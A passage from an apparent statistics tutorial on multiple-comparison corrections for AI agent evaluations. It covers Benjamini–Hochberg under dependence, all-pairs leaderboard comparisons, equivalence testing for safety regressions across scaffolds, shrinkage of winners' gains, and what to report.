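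When there are few strong results, Benjamini–Hochberg is nearly as strict as Bonferroni. In Gong and Wen's study of prompt edits, eleven of 60 tests were significant before correction, and only two remained significant after it. The threshold for the second-smallest p-value was 0.0017, compared with 0.0008 for Bonferroni. All eleven results would have remained significant if the largest of their p-values had been at or below 0.0092. Both remaining results concerned tasks that require a sequence of steps. Edits that added irrelevant or redundant material were associated with accuracy gains 6.0 points lower, and edits that prompted the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains 6.2 points higher. The second result changed sign when Gong and Wen left out one of the data sets, and corrections for multiple tests do not detect that kind of weakness.

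The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds adapt to the number of significant results, so the choice of family often matters less than it does for Bonferroni. Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate this with a disputed study of children exposed to low levels of lead, whose 35 outcomes fell into three groups. Hochberg's method, which limits the family-wise error rate, gives six significant outcomes if each group is a separate family and only two if all 35 form one family. Benjamini–Hochberg gives nine in both cases.

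### Whether the limit holds with a shared baseline

The proof given earlier requires independent tests, but comparisons that share a baseline are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the same limit holds under a form of positive dependence. If a configuration is equal to the baseline, a higher value of its test statistic must not lower the chance that the other statistics are high. Formally, consider any set of values that the statistics can't leave when some of them increase. The probability that the statistics are in this set must not fall as the statistic of a true null hypothesis rises.

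They list one-sided comparisons of several treatments with one control as meeting the condition. Approximately normal statistics meet it if no comparison with a true null hypothesis is negatively correlated with any other comparison. Comparisons of agents usually satisfy this, but two configurations' differences from the baseline can be negatively correlated if both are much more like the baseline than like each other. With one-sided exact tests, Benjamini–Hochberg finds seven improvements in the constructed example, because G's p-value of 0.018 is below its threshold of 0.035.

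Two-sided tests can break the condition. If the baseline has an unusually good run, every configuration looks worse by comparison. Copies of the baseline may then appear significantly worse, which adds false positives, while real improvements look smaller, so some are no longer significant. Both changes increase the share of significant results that are false. In a one-sided test for improvement, the same run would make both true and false positives less likely.

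For about twenty years, many statisticians nevertheless believed that the limit held for two-sided tests of normal statistics with any correlations. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with an example in which the FDR exceeds 1.04% at a nominal level of 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about 90 minutes. In the example, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and the same source of luck affects every test. Sun traces the excess to rare occasions when this luck moves the test statistics for true nulls away from zero and those for real effects towards it, as a good run of the baseline would.

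Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that the FDR of two-sided tests can reach at least 6.3% at a nominal level of 5%. All the correlations in Lei's construction are positive, as they usually are with a shared baseline. However, the construction requires a very large number of tests, and the common luck must have almost no effect on the test results for true nulls but almost entirely determine those for real effects. Less extreme designs show little or no excess. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, calculated that 200 two-sided tests with one real effect and moderate correlations have an FDR of 4.97% at a nominal level of 5%, and 0.502% at 0.5%.

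For ten comparisons, the proven upper limits are much higher than any of these figures. *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Ghosh and Sarkar, 2026) derives a limit that depends on the correlations. If every correlation is 0.5, the FDR of ten two-sided tests at the 5% level is at most about 13%. Wei proved a limit that holds for any number of two-sided normal tests, but it is 41% at the 5% level.

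The 5% limit holds for certain in some cases. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proved it for three tests with any correlations when every null hypothesis is true. When the comparisons share only the chance variation in the baseline's score, Lei's analysis shows that the p-values of the true nulls are positively dependent among themselves. This guarantees the limit if every null hypothesis is true, or if the real differences are so large that they are always significant. Any excess over 5% must then come from real differences that are only sometimes significant. The excess is probably small for ten ordinary configurations, but a developer who wants a proven limit should use one-sided tests or a stricter method.

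### The version for any dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also provided a version that is valid however the tests depend on each other. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

which is 2.93 for ten comparisons. To see where the sum comes from, divide the range of p-values from 0 to α into m bands of width α/m. A true null with a p-value in the k-th band can be significant only if there are at least k significant results, so it adds at most 1/k to the false share. Its p-value falls in each band with probability α/m, so its average contribution is at most α/m times the sum. The ordinary method therefore has an FDR of at most 14.6% for ten comparisons under any dependence, and dividing the thresholds by 2.93 brings this down to 5%.

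In the constructed example, the first four thresholds become 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051 and 0.0068. The p-values for B and C are above their thresholds, but D's p-value of 0.0066 is below its threshold of 0.0068, so A to D are all significant.

Holm's method finds the same four, also works under any dependence, and limits the chance of any false positive. With ten comparisons, Benjamini–Yekutieli has looser thresholds than Holm's method only for the fifth- and sixth-smallest p-values, and the difference is less than 3%. Benjamini–Yekutieli's threshold for the smallest p-value is about a third of Bonferroni's, so it can miss a single clear winner that Bonferroni would find. It becomes useful in large families. With 325 comparisons, its thresholds are looser than Holm's from the seventh-smallest p-value to the 319th.

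### All pairs of agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0

A 2026 analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 used Benjamini–Hochberg on a family of that size, comparing all 325 pairs of 26 agents on the public leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 command-line tasks, and agents attempt each one at least five times. The analysis used a bootstrap that kept all the attempts at a task together.

About 77% of the pairs differed significantly at an FDR of 5%, but 24 of the 25 gaps between agents next to each other in the ranking were within the noise. The agents in places 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Most pairs on a leaderboard are far apart, so a high proportion of significant pairs does not mean that the ranking is reliable.

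With about 250 significant pairs, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is roughly 0.038, which is hardly stricter than no correction. Bonferroni's would be 0.00015. If the FDR is at its 5% limit, about twelve of the 250 results are false on average. These are most likely to be comparisons between agents with similar scores, which also matter most to someone choosing between two good agents. Benjamini and Yekutieli's proof doesn't cover comparisons of all pairs, although they report simulations in which the FDR stayed within its limit.

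Changing the scaffold often made more difference than moving up a place in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5's best and worst scores across four scaffolds were 15 points apart, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on two scaffolds were 22 points apart. Luck probably accounts for part of the 15-point gap, because it is between the extremes of four scores.

The analysis describes the remaining 23% of pairs as statistically equivalent, but a non-significant result does not show that two agents are equivalent. Suppose the difference between two agents' success rates has a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks. With 89 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 3.7 points. If one agent leads by 3 points, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about −4 to +10, so the agents could be equally good, or the leading agent could be about 10 points better.

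To show that two agents are practically equivalent, the developer has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, such as 3 points. The agents are then equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between −3 and +3. With the same standard deviation, showing this would take about 370 tasks even if the two agents had the same score.

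## Which correction to choose, and how to report the result

Besides tests for single comparisons, Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling many tests at once, including no correction. In each simulated evaluation, 3, 5, 10 or 20 groups (models, prompts or agents) answered the same 15 to 1,000 items. Scores were pass/fail, continuous from 0 to 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. The family included a test for every pair of groups, so it ranged from 3 to 190 tests. Arawjo simulated each combination of settings 500 times.

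Power here means "best-arm power", the share of simulations in which the truly best group differs significantly from every other group. With 20 groups, all 19 comparisons with the best group must be significant. This standard suits a leaderboard meant to identify a clear leader, but it is much stricter than a developer needs when deciding whether to replace a baseline.

The table gives average results for the ten corrections. The last two columns come from samples of 10 to 100 questions from real benchmarks, with three or five models.

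| Correction | Pass/fail: FWER | Pass/fail: power | Continuous: FWER | Continuous: power | Real pass/fail: FWER | Real pass/fail: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Max-T, one threshold | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 40.4% | 4.2% | 12.7% |
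| Romano–Wolf (step-down max-T) | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young permutation | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Joint bootstrap | 2.7% | 21.7% | 3.0% | 39.4% | 1.9% | 11.0% |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

Replacing Bonferroni with Holm's method adds about one percentage point of power. The best method that controls the family-wise error rate adds two or three. The pattern is the same for ratings from 1 to 5, where power is 38.2% with Bonferroni, 39.4% with Holm and 40.5% with both Shaffer and Romano–Wolf. By comparison, replacing the exact McNemar test with the mid-p version added about five points in Arawjo's single pass/fail comparisons.

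Holm's error rate matches Bonferroni's because the simulations measured it with all groups equal, and both methods compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold. The low rates for Benjamini–Hochberg were also measured with all groups equal, so they don't show its family-wise error rate when some groups really differ. Benjamini–Hochberg does not limit that rate to 5%, which is why it has more power.

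Friedman–Nemenyi is an older method from machine learning that compares the groups' average ranks across items. Its usual formula assumes that ties are rare, but two groups tie on every item that both pass or both fail, so it has hardly any power on pass/fail scores.

Bonferroni was much stricter on pass/fail data when there were few items. Its family-wise error rate was 0.2% with 15 items, 1.0% with 30, 2.6% with 100 and 3.8% with 1,000. Much of the extra strictness in small evaluations therefore comes from the coarse steps between possible p-values. On continuous data, where the steps matter less, the rate fell from 4.2% with three groups to 2.3% with twenty, because all-pairs comparisons overlap more as the number of groups grows.

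### Where resampling fails

Resampling methods came closest to the 5% target on average, but they were unreliable in small samples. Romano–Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 7.8% with ten questions from real benchmarks, and Westfall–Young reached 6.9% on simulated pass/fail data with 50 items. The problem is worst when nearly every item has the same outcome. If a group fails only one or two items, the resampled data vary too little to show how much its score could change.

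The confidence intervals were less reliable than the p-values. With 15 pass/fail items, the max-T intervals all contained their true differences only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. In the worst scenario with real differences, they did so only 3% of the time.

Arawjo therefore recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's method at any sample size if a group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, such as four failures in 100 tasks. For a developer who compares configurations only with a baseline, Shaffer's method is the same as Holm's, so Holm's can be used wherever Arawjo recommends Shaffer's.

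For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, whose intervals were about 5% narrower than Bonferroni's on pass/fail data and 9% narrower on ratings. But the two corrections' cut-offs differ by less than half a percent, so most of that gap must come from some other difference in how the simulation built the intervals, and it is not a good reason to prefer Šidák.

### How much the choice changed in two studies

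Mandujano Reyes applied several corrections to pairwise comparisons of six open models with about seven billion parameters each. The models answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level before correction. The same three pairs remained significant under both Bonferroni and Holm.

Whether one of those three pairs was significant depended on the method of analysis. A mixed model, which estimates how much scores vary between subjects and between questions, gave a p-value of 0.0034 for the 3.8-point gap between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B. This is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, so Mandujano Reyes counts the pair as a near miss. Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13 = 0.0038, so all three pairs would be significant with Holm's method under either analysis.

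An error in the analysis could have reduced statistical power more than the correction did. Mandujano Reyes's first mixed model accounted for subjects but not for individual questions, so it lost the benefit of pairing. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points instead of 1.30, the same loss of precision as discarding nearly a third of the questions.

Mandujano Reyes also recommends an omnibus test before any claim about pairs. That test was significant here (p = 0.0005). However, Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate without it, so a developer who uses either can skip it.

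In larger families, Holm's method can be almost identical to Bonferroni. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) audited how language models rate fictional people. It tested 738 combinations of two identities, such as a gender and a sexual orientation, to find those that changed the ratings by more or less than the sum of the separate effects. To compare methods, the researchers built artificial datasets from real model answers and planted effects of known size. The table shows results for a standard regression test on nine personality and symptom scales.

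| Correction | Planted effects found | Share of flagged combinations that were correct | Datasets with a false flag when nothing was planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 77.6% | 93% | 36% |
| Holm | 77.6% | 92% | 36% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 89.3% | 64% | 38% |

Testing 738 combinations on nine scales takes about 6,600 tests, so even after 100 significant results, Holm's threshold is just 1.5% looser than Bonferroni's. On the real answers of 13 open models, Bonferroni and Holm both flagged between 14 and 38 combinations per model, while Benjamini–Hochberg flagged between 26 and 119.

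Bonferroni gave at least one false flag in 36% of the datasets with no planted effects, far above its 5% limit. The ordinary regression test assumes that the noise is the same in every combination, which made some p-values too small. With standard errors that allow the noise to vary, the rate under Bonferroni fell to 9.3%, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 93% to 98%. The test still found 75.6% of the planted effects. Fixing the test was therefore a better way to reduce false positives than switching to any other correction.

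Benjamini–Hochberg's 64% also looks much worse than a false discovery rate of 5%. This is partly due to invalid p-values and partly because the method limits the share of false positives among significant tests, whereas Rahul and colleagues counted combinations. A real effect may be significant on several scales and a false one usually on only one, but each counts as one combination. Similarly, if an agent developer tests ten configurations on nine metrics and 5% of the significant results are false, the share of false claims among the configurations reported as better than the baseline can be much higher.

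### Choosing by purpose

These differences are small enough that developers should choose the method that suits their purpose. The last column shows the result of each choice for the ten configurations in the constructed example, using two-sided exact tests unless stated otherwise.

| Purpose | Comparisons | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce one winner | Ten with the baseline | Bonferroni | A passes and has the largest gain |
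| Identify every improvement | Ten with the baseline | Holm | A to D |
| Pick candidates for further testing | Ten with the baseline | Benjamini–Hochberg | A to F |
| Publish a ranking | All 55 pairs | Romano–Wolf or Shaffer | Requires every agent's result on every task |
| Look for harm | Ten, one-sided for a decline | No correction, then a retest | No alarm (J has p = 0.34) |

**If the developer wants to pick one winner,** Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni, and a one-sided test chosen in advance helps more than a different correction. The developer can then say that A beats the baseline, but not that A is the best of the ten, because it leads B and C by only three tasks out of 200. That claim would require showing that A beats each of the others, which was possible in only about a fifth of the simulated evaluations with pass/fail scores.

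Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer who is making a shortlist of configurations to retest on fresh tasks, because an improvement left off the list may never be found. The developer can also skip significance testing and retest as many of the top scorers as the budget allows. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful when the budget is flexible, because the length of its list depends on the evidence.

When the family includes all pairs, the results rarely support a strict ranking. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, 12 of the 15 pairs were not significantly different after correction. A report is more accurate if it groups the agents that the data can't separate, as Arawjo's software does.

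Correcting for 55 pairs also doesn't test whether the order would hold with a different scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this on nine agent benchmarks. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairings of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models judged across scaffolds. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the score for models by at most 0.10. A ranking of configurations can therefore be trustworthy even when the ranking of models it implies is not. Even high overall reliability doesn't guarantee that adjacent entries are in the right order, as on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

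### Looking for harm

Corrections reduce false alarms but increase misses, which is a bad trade-off when a developer wants to know whether a change has made an agent less safe.

Suppose a benchmark has 80% power to detect a certain drop in safety with a single two-sided test, and one of ten configurations has such a drop. With Bonferroni, the developer misses it half the time. An uncorrected one-sided test for a decline, at the 0.05 level, misses it only 12% of the time. But it produces an average of 0.45 false alarms among the nine harmless configurations, compared with 0.02 for Bonferroni.

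Skipping the correction is then better if missing a real drop is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that any of the ten configurations has the drop, this threshold rises to about 12 times. A false alarm usually means one more run of the benchmark, and releasing an unsafe agent will often be far worse than twelve extra runs.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change the measured safety of six models. It compared three scaffolds with a baseline, which was a direct call to the model. The ReAct scaffold lets the model use simple tools over several steps. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second instance of the model criticises the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the results. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy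 (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. The study scored 60,112 responses and used Holm's method to correct for the three comparisons with the baseline.

| Scaffold | Change in safe responses (points) | 95% interval | Raw p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
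| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

All three declines are significant, and would also be significant with Bonferroni. But Gringras had decided in advance that a change of less than 2 points in either direction would not matter. The 90% intervals for ReAct (−1.19 to −0.30) and multi-agent (−1.37 to −0.28) lie within that margin, so both scaffolds are practically equivalent to the baseline even though they are significantly worse. The study had enough responses to detect drops this small.

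Equivalence tests suit a search for harm because a configuration counts as safe only if the data rule out a drop larger than the margin. The dangerous error in these tests is to clear a harmful configuration, and the chance of doing so at least once grows with the number of tests. The correction is therefore needed if the developer will deploy any configuration that passes. For ten configurations, Bonferroni replaces the 90% interval with a 99% interval. For the three scaffolds, it requires 96.7% intervals, which would still lie within the 2-point margin for ReAct and multi-agent.

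This protection requires many tasks. In the earlier example with a 3-point margin, clearing a configuration takes about 370 tasks if it is the only one tested and about 900 if it is one of ten.

Averaging across models or benchmarks can also hide harm. Map-reduce changed the overall rate of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points, which was not significant, but on the same questions the rate fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. When Gringras tested each scaffold on each benchmark, only four of the 12 differences were small enough to count as equivalent. Pooling models or benchmarks leaves fewer tests to correct for, but a developer deploying one model needs that model's own result.

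A confirmed drop still needs an explanation. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options before passing the parts on. Gringras concludes that some of the measured loss may come from this change of format rather than from less safe behaviour.

### Why the best gain is too large

A correction can show that A probably beats the baseline, but it doesn't change A's estimated gain of 9.0 points. That estimate is likely too high, because the developer singled out A for a high score that was partly due to luck.

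Comparing ten copies of the baseline with the baseline itself shows how large the effect is. With 200 tasks and 25 discordant pairs per copy, the standard error of each copy's gain is √25/200, or 2.5 points. If sharing a baseline gives the gains a correlation of one half, half of their variance is common to all ten copies. This common part averages zero over many experiments. The rest is independent between copies and has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √0.5 = 1.8 points. The largest of ten independent normal values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean, so the best copy looks on average about 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.7 points better than the baseline.

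A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse among the results that pass it. Suppose a configuration has a true gain of 5 points and a standard error of 2.7. Without correction, its measured gain must be at least 5.3 points to be significant, and the measured gains that pass average about 7.4. With Bonferroni for ten comparisons, the minimum rises to 7.6 points and the average to about 9. A developer who reports only gains that pass the Bonferroni threshold would, on average, report nearly double the true gain.

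Bonferroni-corrected confidence intervals avoid this problem because their 95% guarantee applies to all ten intervals together. The interval for the best configuration is therefore valid however the developer chose that configuration. A reader should pay more attention to A's interval of 1.5 to 16.5 points than to the 9.0-point estimate at its center.

The simplest remedy is to run A and the baseline again on fresh tasks and report the new gain, which is right on average. This works only if the developer reports the new result whatever it is, because publishing it only when it is significant would exaggerate the gain again.

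When there are no fresh tasks, a hierarchical model can reduce the estimate. It treats the configurations' true gains as draws from a common distribution and pulls each observed gain towards the average:

adjusted gain = average gain + w × (observed gain − average gain)

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true gains and s² is the variance of the noise that affects each configuration separately. If the observed gains vary no more than noise alone would cause, τ² is close to zero and every estimate moves to the average. If they vary much more, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change.

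The ten observed gains in the constructed example average 5.2 points and have a variance of 11.4. With a correlation of one half between the differences, s² is about 3.0, which leaves about 8.4 for τ² and gives w = 0.74. A's gain falls from 9.0 to 8.0 points, and J's rises from −1.5 to 0.3.

This adjustment can't correct for luck that all the configurations share. If the baseline had a bad run, the average of 5.2 points is too high, and only new runs of the baseline or fresh tasks will show it. Ten configurations also give only a rough estimate of τ², and the model will lower the estimated gain of a configuration that really is exceptional.

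Hardy and colleagues used a larger hierarchical model to estimate the ability of AI models across nine agent benchmarks. They compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four other benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 when models were ranked by a simple average of scores. The check covered only 6 to 20 models per benchmark, and the intervals for the two methods overlap. The hierarchical model also allows for differences between scaffolds and benchmarks, so shrinkage may account for only part of the improvement.

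### What to report

Many papers give readers nothing to check. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. For a comparison of agent configurations, a reader needs the following:

- the number of configurations tried, including abandoned ones, and which comparisons form the family
- whether the developer fixed the family, the test and the correction before seeing the scores
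- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and how the analysis handled repeated runs and related tasks
- for every comparison, the wins, losses, gain and raw p-value
- the adjusted p-values, labelled with the method and the overall level
- confidence intervals, with a note on whether they are corrected
- whether the announced gain comes from the tasks used to choose the winner or from fresh ones
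- for any claim of equivalence, the margin and when the developer chose it

Raw p-values for the whole family are especially useful because readers can use them to apply a different correction or choose a different family of comparisons. Readers often can't do this from adjusted p-values alone, because several comparisons can share the same adjusted value.

In the constructed example, the entry for A could show that, out of 200 tasks, A solved 24 that the baseline failed and failed 6 that the baseline solved. The gain is 9.0 percentage points, with a Bonferroni-corrected interval of 1.5 to 16.5. The raw p-value is 0.0014 by a two-sided exact McNemar test, and the Holm-adjusted p-value for ten planned comparisons is 0.014. The entry should also note that the developer selected A using these same tasks, and give the result of any retest next to the original gain.

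Results that depend on a debatable choice need a second analysis. In the study of scaffolds, leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 raised ReAct's Holm-adjusted p-value from 0.017 to 0.159 and multi-agent's from 0.017 to 0.086. Gringras also ran 384 alternative analyses that varied nine choices. The multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74% of these, although the main analysis found a small significant decline. The decline under map-reduce was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis. Holm's method could correct for the three comparisons, but not for the choice among hundreds of possible analyses.
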